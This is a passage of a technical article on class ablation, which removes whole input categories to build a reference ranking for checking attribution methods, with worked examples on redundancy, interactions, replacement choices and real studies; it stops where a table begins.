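# Class ablation as a check on explanation methods: removing whole input categories and comparing the result with attribution rankings

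## What class ablation is and why explanation methods need a reference

Class ablation is a procedure for checking explanations of machine-learning models. An experimenter removes every instance of one class from a model's inputs, such as every chair from a set of indoor scenes, and measures how much worse the model performs. Repeating this for other classes ranks them by importance, and the experimenter compares that ranking with the one an explanation method produced for the same model. Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, use the name for a test on a robot-localisation network. Without changing the trained network, they removed all objects of one class, recorded the change in performance and divided it by the frequency of the class. Other researchers call much the same test leave-one-out.

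Class ablation is used to check attribution methods, which score each part of an input (a pixel, a word, an object) for its influence on the model's output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods contradict each other about the same prediction. They also ran six methods on models for four datasets. On a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negative rank correlations for multiple predictions, meaning that one method tended to rank high what the other ranked low. In 86% of responses, practitioners shown such conflicts either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

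Explanation methods are hard to check because we have no true explanation of a model to compare them with. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone who had the true explanation would not need an explanation method. Checking whether methods agree does not help much either, because methods that agree closely can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out. Class ablation offers a way around the problem by removing whole categories of input and measuring the effect on the model directly.

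### The attribution methods

Five methods recur in the studies. In the formulas, f(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, and xᵢ is one part of the input x.

Gradient saliency scores each part of the input by |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes very slightly. It takes little compute, but it misses parts whose effect has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034.

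Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for absence (often a black image), and accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so in the levelled-off example the method recovers the full 0.993. But they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ each score ½. With the baseline (1, 0), they score 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the point.

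The Shapley value comes from game theory. For one part of an input, it is the average change in the model's output when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. Adding part i to the set S of parts already present changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. An exact calculation for d parts takes 2ᵈ evaluations, so Shapley value sampling averages over randomly drawn orders instead.

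Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks, whose last convolutional layer produces coarse maps Aᵏ, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. The method weights each map by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The result is a heat map of the regions that support the class.

Attention weights are numbers that some networks, including transformers, use to combine information from different parts of the input. Reading them as an explanation requires no extra computation. But critics have shown that quite different attention patterns can yield nearly the same prediction. Others defend attention as one plausible explanation among several.

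Because these methods work so differently, some disagreement is to be expected even if each one works correctly, as the two baselines for x₁ · x₂ show. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how methods measure effects, and much less to differences in quality. This matters for class ablation because removing a category is another way of measuring an effect.

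### The procedure on an invented example

Suppose a model names the type of room in a photograph, and an experimenter wants to know how much it relies on chairs, lamps and sinks. The experimenter fixes these input categories before looking at any explanation. The test set's 200 photographs contain 600 chairs, 200 lamps and 100 sinks.

On the untouched photographs, the model names 180 rooms correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The experimenter edits out all 600 chairs, runs the model again and gets 86%. Restoring the chairs and removing the lamps gives 88%, and restoring the lamps and removing the sinks gives 70%. The drops are 4, 2 and 20 percentage points, so the reference ranking is sinks, chairs, lamps. This is single removal, because each removal starts from the complete photographs. Three categories require four test runs, and the same reference can be used for every attribution method.

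An attribution method has scored every object in every photograph, averaging 0.05 for chairs, 0.04 for lamps and 0.25 for sinks. To obtain an attribution ranking, the experimenter has to combine the 600 chair scores into one number, and do the same for each of the other classes. Averaging the scores puts sinks first, then chairs, then lamps, but summing them puts chairs first because there are so many chairs.

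| Category | Instances | Accuracy without it | Drop (points) | Drop per 100 instances | Mean score | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 600 | 86% | 4 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 30 |
| Lamps | 200 | 88% | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 8 |
| Sinks | 100 | 70% | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 25 |

The last step is to compare the two rankings, usually with a rank correlation. Comparing rankings makes more sense than comparing values, because 24 of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed said that values from different methods are not directly comparable.

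The method in the example agrees perfectly with the reference ranking when its scores are averaged within each category, but it gets the top category wrong when they are summed. Both ways of combining scores have precedents. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) sum the scores of the yes-or-no columns that represent a single categorical variable in a table. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) likewise uses the sum of several text sources' scores to predict the effect of removing them all. XRAI, an image method that Sarpong and Commey describe, averages Integrated Gradients over a region by summing them and dividing by the region's area.

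A sum is best compared with the raw drop, since both measure the category as a whole. An average is best compared with the drop per instance, the frequency normalisation that Bissessur and colleagues used. In the example, the normalised drops give the order sinks, lamps, chairs. Comparing sums with raw drops leaves one pair in the wrong order (chairs and sinks), and so does comparing averages with normalised drops (chairs and lamps). The perfect agreement appeared only because the experimenter compared a per-instance score with a whole-category drop. If a study does not state how it combined its scores, readers cannot rule out this kind of accidental agreement.

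A chair may count towards "office" in one photograph and against "bedroom" in the next, so its positive and negative attribution scores would cancel if they were simply added. Hameed and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the scores when they need one importance value for a whole dataset.

Even when carefully calculated, a combined score is only a substitute for an explanation of the group. *GRANITE* (2026) holds that explanations of single features and explanations of groups describe fundamentally different aspects of a model. Methods may also agree more when they score larger parts of the input. On images, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored whole image segments. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a noise-averaged form of saliency, which they compared pixel by pixel.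 The two pairs consist of different methods, though, so the size of the parts may not fully explain the difference.

### Which classes, and which ablation

Both words in the name have another, more common meaning. In class ablation, a class is a kind of thing found in the input. In the localisation study the classes are objects such as chairs and trash cans, while the network's task is to match a place to a map. Elsewhere in machine learning, a class is usually a label that a classifier predicts. In the example those labels are kitchen, office and bedroom, and all of them remain possible answers after the chairs are removed.

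An ablation study usually removes parts of the model. Bissessur and colleagues also report one of this kind, scored by PR-AUC. This is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a system finds the few true matches among many false ones. The full network scored 0.72, and a version without its attention block scored 0.09. The difference shows what the attention block contributes to the design, but not whether chairs or trash cans matter to the finished network.

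### Why researchers call the removal effect ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two meanings of "ground truth" in this field. The term can refer to the process that generated the data, in which kitchens have sinks. It can also refer to the model's behaviour, meaning the features that influence its predictions, whether or not it has learned the right relationships. The reference ranking describes the model's behaviour. If the room model did not use sinks, removing them would leave its accuracy at 90%, even if the connection between sinks and kitchens is obvious to a person.

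*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. Researchers who judge explanations by eye are measuring plausibility, often without noticing. Mucsányi and colleagues cite the original paper on Integrated Gradients, which reported as a sensible result that a translation model's German word "morgen" drew mostly on the English "morning". The result looks sensible, but the model may have used something else, in which case the explanation would be wrong.

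Human annotations do not solve this problem. A common test scores a heat map by how well it overlaps with a box someone drew around the object. If the model recognises cars by the road behind them, a heat map that correctly highlights the road will score badly. Class ablation does not use such boxes as the correct answer. People's expectations influence which categories are on the list, but the 20-point drop for sinks was measured on this model under this intervention, and nobody had to specify beforehand which parts of the image the model should use.

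### Where the name claims too much

The qualification "under this intervention" matters because a removal effect depends on the performance measure, what replaces the removed parts of the input, and what else the input contains.

A ranking based on lost accuracy measures how useful each input category is to the model, which is often the same as how much the model relies on it, but not always. For example, if the room model relies heavily on lamps and mislabels bedrooms as offices because of them, removing the lamps would raise accuracy. Lamps would then come last in the reference ranking, and an attribution method that correctly reported the model's heavy reliance on them would fail the comparison. Measuring how much the outputs change, instead of how much accuracy falls, would produce a different ranking.

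There is no agreed measure of faithfulness against which to check these choices. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three established measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the explanation's scores predict and the change that occurs. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the top-ranked parts of the input are kept, and comprehensiveness is the fall when only those parts are removed. The choice of measure therefore needs to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

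Replacement is the more practical worry, because something has to fill the space where the sink was. If the editing tool paints in a bare worktop that the model mistakes for a desk, the worktop causes part of the 20-point drop. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a photograph of a flatworm from which researchers had masked out scattered patches. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled it a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of the patches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that when a prediction falls after a removal, it is hard to tell whether lost information or introduced noise caused the fall. Removal can produce off-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data, and careful replacement only reduces the risk. For tabular data, Hameed and colleagues always substitute a valid category, such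 as the most common one.

The effect of removing a category also depends on which other categories are present. In *ModelLens*, a system that recommends machine-learning models for a task, a model's name and its written description each help considerably when used alone, but each adds less when the other is present. *ModelLens* (2026) notes that removing one feature at a time obscures this overlap. Such interaction and redundancy can make an important category look unnecessary.

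The reference also resembles some of the methods it is supposed to judge. Occlusion, one of the oldest attribution methods, covers a part of the input and records the fall in the output. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a Shapley estimate that uses a single set, the one in which everything else is present. Class ablation is in effect occlusion of a whole category, with the effect measured on performance instead of a single output. Shapley value sampling therefore resembles the reference in that both remove parts of the input, whereas gradient saliency measures the response to tiny changes and never removes anything. If saliency agrees poorly with the reference ranking, this may be because it measures a different quantity, but it would still be a poor guide to what happens when a category is removed.

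### How it differs from a deletion test

The deletion test, the more common check on attribution methods, also removes parts of an input, but in the order given by the explanation being tested. The experimenter removes the part with the highest score, measures performance, removes the next part without restoring the first, and continues until nothing is left. The explanation that produces the steepest fall in performance is judged the best.

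In the room example, suppose accuracy is 64% when chairs and sinks are both missing. A method that ranks chairs above sinks produces the accuracy sequence 90%, 86%, 64%. A method that ranks sinks above chairs produces 90%, 70%, 64%, and scores better because accuracy falls sooner. Each method's ranking determines which altered photographs it is tested on, and the removals accumulate. Class ablation applies the same removals regardless of the explanations, and starts each time from intact inputs. However, it is coarser. A deletion test on single objects can expose a method that gives high scores to the wrong chairs, while class ablation will pass that method as long as it ranks chairs as a whole correctly.

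The curves from deletion tests are hard to interpret without comparisons, so Hameed and colleagues add three. They delete features in random order, insert meaningless random features to see which real ones score no higher, and train a model on shuffled labels to measure the performance of a model that has learned nothing. If a curve falls below that level, damage to the inputs has probably distorted it.

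The test sometimes fails to separate the methods. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) reports a deletion test on microscope images of 30 rock grains, with random deletion as the comparison. The test did not establish a ranking of the attribution procedures or show that any of them was equivalent to random order. With so few grains, this is weak evidence about the procedures. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) used a medical setting and included an attribution map with every score outside the expert-marked region set to zero, so the map contained no false attributions and should have done well. After comparing the results, the paper rejected ablation tests as a meaningful measure of attribution quality in that setting. Its objection concerns the values used to replace removed inputs,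 and class ablation also requires such values.

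## What removal measures when categories interact or carry the same information

Single removal measures how much a model loses when one category is removed alone, so the result depends on the categories that remain. If two categories carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and both look unimportant. If the model needs two categories together, removing either one eliminates the benefit of both, so the same loss is counted twice. In both cases, an attribution method can differ from the reference ranking without being wrong.

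### Performance as a function of the categories present

Let N stand for all the categories on the experimenter's list, and let v(S) be the model's performance when only the categories in the set S are present. In the room example, v(N) is the 90% accuracy on untouched photographs. The single-removal effect of a category i is

R(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

which for sinks is 90 − 70 = 20 points. The Shapley value, the average of what i adds over all orders in which the categories can arrive, uses the same function:

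φ(i) = Σ_S [1 / (d · C(d−1, |S|))] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of categories, S runs over all the sets that leave out i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. With three categories, each category is added first in a third of the orders and last in another third. Removing a single category measures what it contributes when it is added last, so R(i) is one term of the Shapley average, with a weight of 1/d. The other terms measure what the category adds when at least one other category is missing.

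Two categories interact when the effect of removing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The difference is

I(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without i and j)

and the drop from removing both is R(i) + R(j) − I(i, j). In the room example accuracy fell to 64% without chairs and sinks, so I = 90 − 86 − 70 + 64 = −2. The joint drop of 26 points is slightly larger than the 4 and 20 points that the separate removals would suggest. A negative value means that each category partly covers for the other, and a positive value means that the model gets more from the pair than from the two separately.

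If contributions add, a category contributes the same number of points whichever other categories are already present. Its Shapley value is an average of these equal contributions, so it equals R(i). An attribution method that estimates Shapley values should therefore reproduce the reference ranking, provided it uses the same performance measure and replaces removed inputs in the same way. A clear disagreement would count against the method.

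### Two worked examples

The redundancy and joint-need examples both count points from the level the model reaches without categories A, B or C. In the redundancy example, A and B each give 30 points alone and still give 30 together. They might be cookers and refrigerators, either of which is enough to recognise a kitchen. C adds 10 points whatever else is present. In the joint-need example, A and B give 20 points together and nothing separately, while C adds 15.

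| Categories present | v in the redundancy example | v in the joint-need example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 15 |
| A and B | 30 | 20 |
| A and C | 40 | 15 |
| B and C | 40 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 35 |

In the redundancy example, removing either A or B leaves performance at 40, because the other carries the same information. Removing C lowers it to 30, so the single-removal effects are 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. In the joint-need example, removing either A or B lowers performance from 35 to 15, because each is useless without the other. Removing C lowers it to 20, so the effects are 20 for A, 20 for B and 15 for C.

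The Shapley values require all six orders. Each entry below gives the points contributed by A, B and C, respectively, when they are added in the order shown on the left.

| Order of arrival | Redundancy: A, B, C add | Joint need: A, B, C add |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30, 0, 10 | 0, 20, 15 |
| A, C, B | 30, 0, 10 | 0, 20, 15 |
| B, A, C | 0, 30, 10 | 20, 0, 15 |
| B, C, A | 0, 30, 10 | 20, 0, 15 |
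| C, A, B | 30, 0, 10 | 0, 20, 15 |
| C, B, A | 0, 30, 10 | 20, 0, 15 |
| Average | 15, 15, 10 | 10, 10, 15 |

The two measures give opposite orders in both examples. Under redundancy, single removal ranks C first and the Shapley value ranks it last. Under joint need, these positions are reversed. A method that computed the Shapley values exactly would have a rank correlation of −1 with the reference, the worst possible score. Disagreement with the reference is therefore not enough to show that an attribution method is wrong.

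Agreement can also mislead. An occlusion method that covers one category at a time would give A, B and C the scores 0, 0 and 10 in the redundancy example and match the reference exactly. Its user would not learn that 30 of the 40 points depend on having at least one of A and B.

The sign of the interaction formula distinguishes redundancy from joint need. For A and B, the result is 40 − 40 − 40 + 10 = −30 under redundancy and 35 − 15 − 15 + 15 = 20 under joint need. A quicker check is to add up the single-removal effects and compare the sum with the total effect, v(N) − v(∅). The sum is 10 against a total of 40 under redundancy, and 55 against a total of 35 under joint need. This check takes only one extra test run, with every category removed, but redundancy in one pair can hide joint need in another.

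Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, consider a language model with two internal representations that play an identical and critical role. If the model needs only one of them, leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero. They also point out that leave-one-out is very coarse when the measure is whether a single prediction is correct, because each part then looks either critical or irrelevant. Class ablation produces finer differences by averaging over a test set, but redundancy can still hide a category's effect. If a refrigerator and a cooker can each stand in for the other in a photograph, that photograph contributes nothing to the measured effect of removing either category alone.

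### Why the Shapley ranking is not the true one either

The argument for replacing single removal with Shapley values as the reference rests on a few conditions that a fair division of credit should meet. A category that never changes the result gets zero, two categories that always have the same effect get the same value, and the values add up to the total. The Shapley value is the only division that meets these conditions and one more, that the values for the sum of two measures equal the sum of the values for each.

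Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that the conditions behind Shapley values, which were designed for dividing winnings among players, suit the features of a statistical model. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many sets of features. Most of these sets give the model too little information to predict well, and it is unclear why its behaviour on them should matter. They also see no reason for importance to add up to a total when features interact. The effect of removing a single feature is easy to interpret as the increase in error, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such interpretation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) adds that the averaging turns even a linear model into a highly non-linear function of how the features and the outcome vary together.

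Verdinelli and Wasserman also describe a case in which the Shapley value gives credit to an irrelevant feature. Suppose an outcome is the sum of nine measurements, each with a variance of 1, plus noise. A tenth measurement does not affect the outcome, but all ten are always equal. The nine together account for a variance of 81. Because the ten measurements are indistinguishable in the data, the Shapley value divides the 81 equally among them, and the irrelevant one receives 8.1. Single removal gives all ten a value of 0, which is right for the irrelevant measurement but misleading for the other nine.

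The choice between the two depends on the decision being made. Someone who wants to know whether a camera system can stop detecting refrigerators needs the single-removal effect, and in the redundancy example the correct answer is that nothing would change. That answer would mislead someone who wants to know which categories performance depends on. The Shapley value gives both A and B credit, but the experimenter has to remove them together to see that they are interchangeable.

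### Correlation in the data and interaction in the model

The interaction formula detects that removal effects do not add up, but two different causes can produce the same number. The categories may be correlated in the data, as cookers and refrigerators are because both occur in kitchens. Or the model may combine them, for example by responding to a desk only when a chair stands next to it. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call only the second cause an interaction and use small examples to show how easily the two are confused.

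The examples concern exam points. Half of the students do their homework, and half do one other thing that affects the result. Performance is the variance in points that the best possible predictor can explain, and the last column gives the interaction formula's value for the two features.

| How the points arise | Correlation between the two | Homework alone | Other feature alone | Both | Interaction formula |
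|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for homework, 4 for long study | Positive | 9 | 9 | 12 | −6 |
| 4 for homework, 2 for a review session | Negative | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | +0.75 |
| 8 for doing either or both, minus 1 | Positive | 9 | 9 | 15 | −3 |

The rule in the top row is purely additive, but the formula gives −6. Students who do their homework also tend to study longer, so each feature contains much of the information in the other. Removing either feature alone loses only 12 − 9 = 3 points of variance, while removing both loses 12.

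The review session in the middle row appears worthless on its own, although it adds 2 points for everyone who attends. Students who attend tend to have skipped their homework, and the points they lose for that exactly cancel the gain. The session's benefit shows once the predictor also has the homework data. The formula gives a positive value, as it would if the predictor combined the two categories, even though the rule does not combine them.

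In the bottom row, the rule combines the features, because doing both earns no more than doing one. This contributes +3 to the formula and the positive correlation contributes −6, so the total is −3, which looks like ordinary redundancy.

The effects of correlation and interaction can even cancel out. König and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ and the features are independent. In the second, the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. An experimenter who evaluated every possible subset of features would therefore get identical results, even though only the second case involves correlation and interaction.

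The method fits the best model that adds up separate contributions from the features. Anything the full model explains beyond this additive model must come from interactions between features, and the rest of the discrepancy comes from correlation. Splitting the effect of one feature or group takes three additional model fits, regardless of the group's size.

In a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acid seemed irrelevant to quality when features were removed one at a time. The decomposition showed that it was one of the best predictors on its own but shared most of its contribution with volatile acidity. Residual sugar predicted little alone but scored high on removal, because sugar also raises a wine's density, and the two have opposing effects on quality that cancel unless the predictor has both. In Californian housing data, longitude and latitude scored high mainly because the predictor combined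 them into a location, while proximity to the ocean scored low because the coordinates could replace it.

These results describe relationships in the data, as captured by the best predictor the researchers could fit. A particular trained network may not use citric acid at all or may depend on it heavily, and the decomposition would not show which. The two causes still call for different responses in class ablation. An experimenter can reasonably treat two strongly correlated categories as one, but if the model itself combines the categories, merging them would hide that part of how it works.

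### Which question each kind of removal answers

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts more than twenty explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results. Single removal and the Shapley value differ only in how they summarise the results. When categories are redundant, the removal method matters just as much, because it determines whether other categories can replace the missing one.

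*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three ways to replace a removed feature without retraining the model. The experimenter can insert a constant value, such as a grey patch, draw values from other examples in the dataset regardless of the rest of the current input, or draw values that are plausible given the rest of the input. When values are drawn, the prediction without the feature is the average prediction over those values. Drawing plausible values is the hardest method and the most prone to error, because it requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

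Suppose B is an exact copy of A, and a trained model uses only A, which contributes 30 points. The three procedures below measure different effects.

| Procedure | Question it answers | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model, insert a constant | How much does this model depend on reading the category? | 30 | 0 |
| Keep the model, insert values that fit the rest of the input | How much does the category tell this model beyond what the rest of the input implies? | 0 | 0 |
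| Remove the category from the training data and retrain | How much worse would a new model be without the category? | 0 | 0 |

If the experimenter replaces A with plausible values inferred from its copy B, this restores A and nothing changes. Similarly, a photo-editing tool would restore a removed sink based on the tap and draining board around it. A model retrained without A learns to use B instead. Only replacing A with a constant value shows that the original model uses A and not B.

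When other features partly predict a feature, removing it and retraining the model measures only part of its effect. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that, for a linear model, this measured effect is the feature's squared coefficient multiplied by the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. If two normally distributed features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the unpredictable part is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the measured effect of removing one is 19% of what it would be if the features were independent. If the experimenter instead keeps the original model fixed and replaces the feature with its average, the test measures the full effect.

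Plausible replacement and retraining give the same answer when the trained model is already the best possible predictor, as König and colleagues assume. Real models are not, so the two results can differ. Retraining also produces a new model, which may have learned something the original never used. Experiments that delete token categories from programs and retrain therefore measure how useful a category is for training a model, and cannot by themselves show whether the original model used it.

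Scores obtained by inserting constants depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, which is a weakness even though constants seem the natural choice for a fixed model. Lin and colleagues prove that two models with identical predictions on all realistic inputs get identical scores under plausible replacement, but may get different scores under simpler replacements such as constants. Constants can therefore distinguish a model that reads A from one that reads B, but they also leave room for artefacts. Other researchers have exploited this dependence on unrealistic inputs by altering models so that LIME and SHAP failed to show their reliance on sensitive features. Removal with plausible values could expose that reliance.

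An attribution method should be compared with a reference that measures the same thing. Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients describe the trained model. If they give A a high score and B none, they are right about that model, and comparing them with a reference built by retraining would wrongly make them look inaccurate.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is to remove categories together when they may carry the same information. For example, if an attribution method ranks cookers high but the reference ranks them low, an experimenter can remove cookers and refrigerators at once. If performance then drops sharply, redundancy explains the disagreement. If performance barely changes, redundancy between those two categories doesn't explain it, and the case against the attribution method becomes stronger.

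Removing categories in pairs is not always enough, though. If three categories each carry the same 30 points, removing any two still causes no drop, because the third remains. The interaction formula gives 0 for every pair, and only removing all three reveals the dependence. The experimenter therefore has to choose joint removals based on what the categories mean or how they occur together in the data, and can still miss an unexpected substitute.

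Another option is to merge correlated categories before the test. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for attribution with a score named BlockCIR. The score measures how consistently a group of features rises and falls with the model's output, and it treats synonyms or duplicated sensors as one unit to avoid counting their signal twice. The groups can come from expert knowledge or from clustering the data. Because BlockCIR removes nothing, it needs no further runs of the model, but it also cannot serve as a removal reference. Merging also loses detail. If a merged category of kitchen appliances turns out to be essential, the experiment no longer shows whether the model uses cookers or refrigerators.

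If the experimenter merges categories in the reference, the attribution scores must be merged too, and adding up the separate scores does not always give the same result as scoring the merged group. Suppose a model gains 30 points only when it sees two particular chairs and a table. The Shapley values for the three objects are 10 each, so the chairs sum to 20 and the table gets 10. If the two chairs are treated as one unit, the chairs and the table get 15 each. *groupShapley* (2021) compares the two calculations and reports that cross-group interactions alone do not make them differ in a simple linear model. This fits the arithmetic, since a term involving one feature from each group is split evenly either way. The calculations differ in the chair example because one group contributes two of the three necessary objects.

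Evaluating every subset of categories gives exact Shapley values and the effect of every joint removal, but each additional category doubles the number of runs. The counts below include the run on intact inputs.

| Categories | Single removal | Single removal and all pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

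With four or six categories, testing every combination is practical as long as the model stays fixed, and researchers have used the results as a reference for MRI scans, which consist of only a few sequences. With retraining, each combination requires a new model. Sampling combinations at random reduces the number of runs, but Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that accurate estimates need a number of sampled combinations proportional to the number of data points, which could mean thousands of refits.

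Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer to correct the single-removal effect by dividing it by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the linear example, this turns 0.19 back into 1. The correction fails for exact copies because it divides zero by zero. A more thorough correction estimates what the removal effect would have been if the feature had been independent of all the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this a Faustian bargain because it requires predicting outcomes for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as kitchens with beds, which introduces errors of its own.

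*MinShap* (2026) also adds features in many orders, but takes each feature's minimum contribution instead of its average, on the grounds that feature selection requires knowing whether a feature stays relevant in every context. In the redundancy example, the minimum is 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C, which correctly identifies A and B as replaceable. The paper needs an additional condition for this to work. In the joint-need example, A also has a minimum of 0 because it adds nothing when it comes before B, yet removing it causes a 20-point drop.

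### How large the differences are in practice

The worked examples are deliberately extreme, but the two measures can also disagree considerably in real systems, as an analysis of commercial data prices shows. In *What Is the Price of Data?*, Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2021) trained models to predict the prices of data products from ten groups of features, such as the volume of data, the words in the description and the delivery method. They reported the effect of removing each group on its own and each group's Shapley value, both in R², the share of price variation that a model explains.

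For a random forest trained on financial data products, single removal and Shapley values both ranked volume first and description second. Delivery method came third by single removal and eighth by Shapley value. The single-removal effects of all ten groups add up to 0.116, whereas the Shapley values add up to 0.831. The single-removal scores therefore miss most of what the model could explain, as expected with redundant groups, because the remaining groups made up for whichever one was removed. Delivery method's change in rank matters less than it appears to, because its removal effect was 0.005 and the next group's was 0.002. Redundancy had made most of the scores so small that tiny differences decide the order.

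More recently, *ModelLens*, which describes the system for recommending machine-learning models, ablated five of the system's inputs: the recommended model's identity code, name and description, and the dataset's identity code and description. For each input, it compared the performance lost by removing that input alone with a Shapley-style average over feasible subsets. The model's name and description can partly replace each other, so removing only one understates its contribution, while the average includes more of it. This is a milder form of the redundancy example, from one system with one obvious overlap.

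The largest test comes from Pinterest, where engineers want to delete useless features from recommendation models without making the models worse. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept a trained ranking model fixed and removed a group of features by shuffling its values among the examples in a batch, so that each example received another's values. They then measured the change in AUC for the model's predictions of one user action. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

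The test covered 189 feature groups and 1.5 million examples. All 189 had passed a screening in which shuffling them individually did not lower AUC. The scores are therefore zero or positive, and a positive score means the model did better without the group. If the effects were additive, shuffling all 189 together would have raised AUC by 6.554%. It actually raised AUC by 3.084%, less than half as much.

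The engineers also removed the groups cumulatively, starting with those that looked least useful. AUC peaked at 3.899% above the baseline after 64 groups, and removing the other 125 brought it down again. Shuffling any one group had not lowered AUC, but 68 of the 176 steps that changed it did, because the model could do without each of these groups only while others were still in place.

Because a single fixed order might give an unrepresentative result, Arun and colleagues repeated the cumulative removal in 20 random orders, made up of pairs in which one order reversed the other. They averaged each group's contribution across the orders to get a sampled Shapley value. These averages broadly preserved the top of the individual ranking, with most disagreement further down, but they did not preserve the boundary between groups that help and groups that harm. Of the 176 groups with a positive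 individual score, only 53 had a positive effect in all 20 orders, and the average group had one in about 14.

Chance in the shuffling is probably not the main explanation, although screening for non-negative scores could inflate the individual sum by selecting groups that scored well by luck. Groups removed among the first 38 in an order raised AUC by 0.0327% on average, close to the 0.0347% implied by the individual scores. Groups removed among the last 38 raised it by only 0.0030%. Since every order also ran backwards, the early and late positions contained equally strong groups, so the decline must come from the earlier removals.

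The averages for single groups remained unreliable. Arun and colleagues put the standard error of the total at 0.008%, but they warn that 20 orders are too few to determine individual Shapley values for 189 groups. Some features enter the model in two places, and one of them averaged +0.080% in one place and −0.050% in the other. Both copies carry the same signal, so there is no correct way to divide it between them, and only their joint effect is well defined.

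The choice of performance measure changed the results even more. For click predictions, the AUC changes from removing each group separately added up to −10.698%, but removing all 189 groups together raised AUC by 1.996% and lowered PR-AUC by 3.769%.

FORTE is strong evidence that feature effects are not additive in a large working model. But it tested only weak features, so it does not show how often interactions would change the order of the important categories that a class ablation usually compares. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that no real user produces, so some of the changes may reflect unfamiliar inputs.

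Joint removal was practical because the engineers had found a way to run many removals in one pass over the data. With 3 million examples, each additional removal took 41 seconds, while a separate run took 45 minutes. Even at 41 seconds each, testing all 17,766 pairs of the 189 groups would take more than eight days, and there are about 8 × 10⁵⁶ subsets, far too many to test. Pinterest therefore tests a few candidate sets jointly, retrains the model without them, and then tries it on live users. For a search model with 111 features, sets of 32, 48 and 59 features all passed the joint removal and the retraining. The set of 59 failed the live test, and Pinterest removed the set of 48.

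## How agreement between the two rankings is measured

An agreement statistic expresses how closely an attribution ranking matches a reference ranking as a single number. The choice of statistic can change which attribution method scores best, and with only a few categories, a high value can easily arise by chance.

### One example, different verdicts

Suppose the experimenter in the room example adds beds and desks to the list and removes each category in turn from the same 200 photographs. Two attribution methods, X and Y, have scored every object. For each method, the experimenter sums the scores within each category and divides by that method's total score.

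| Category | Drop in accuracy (points) | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
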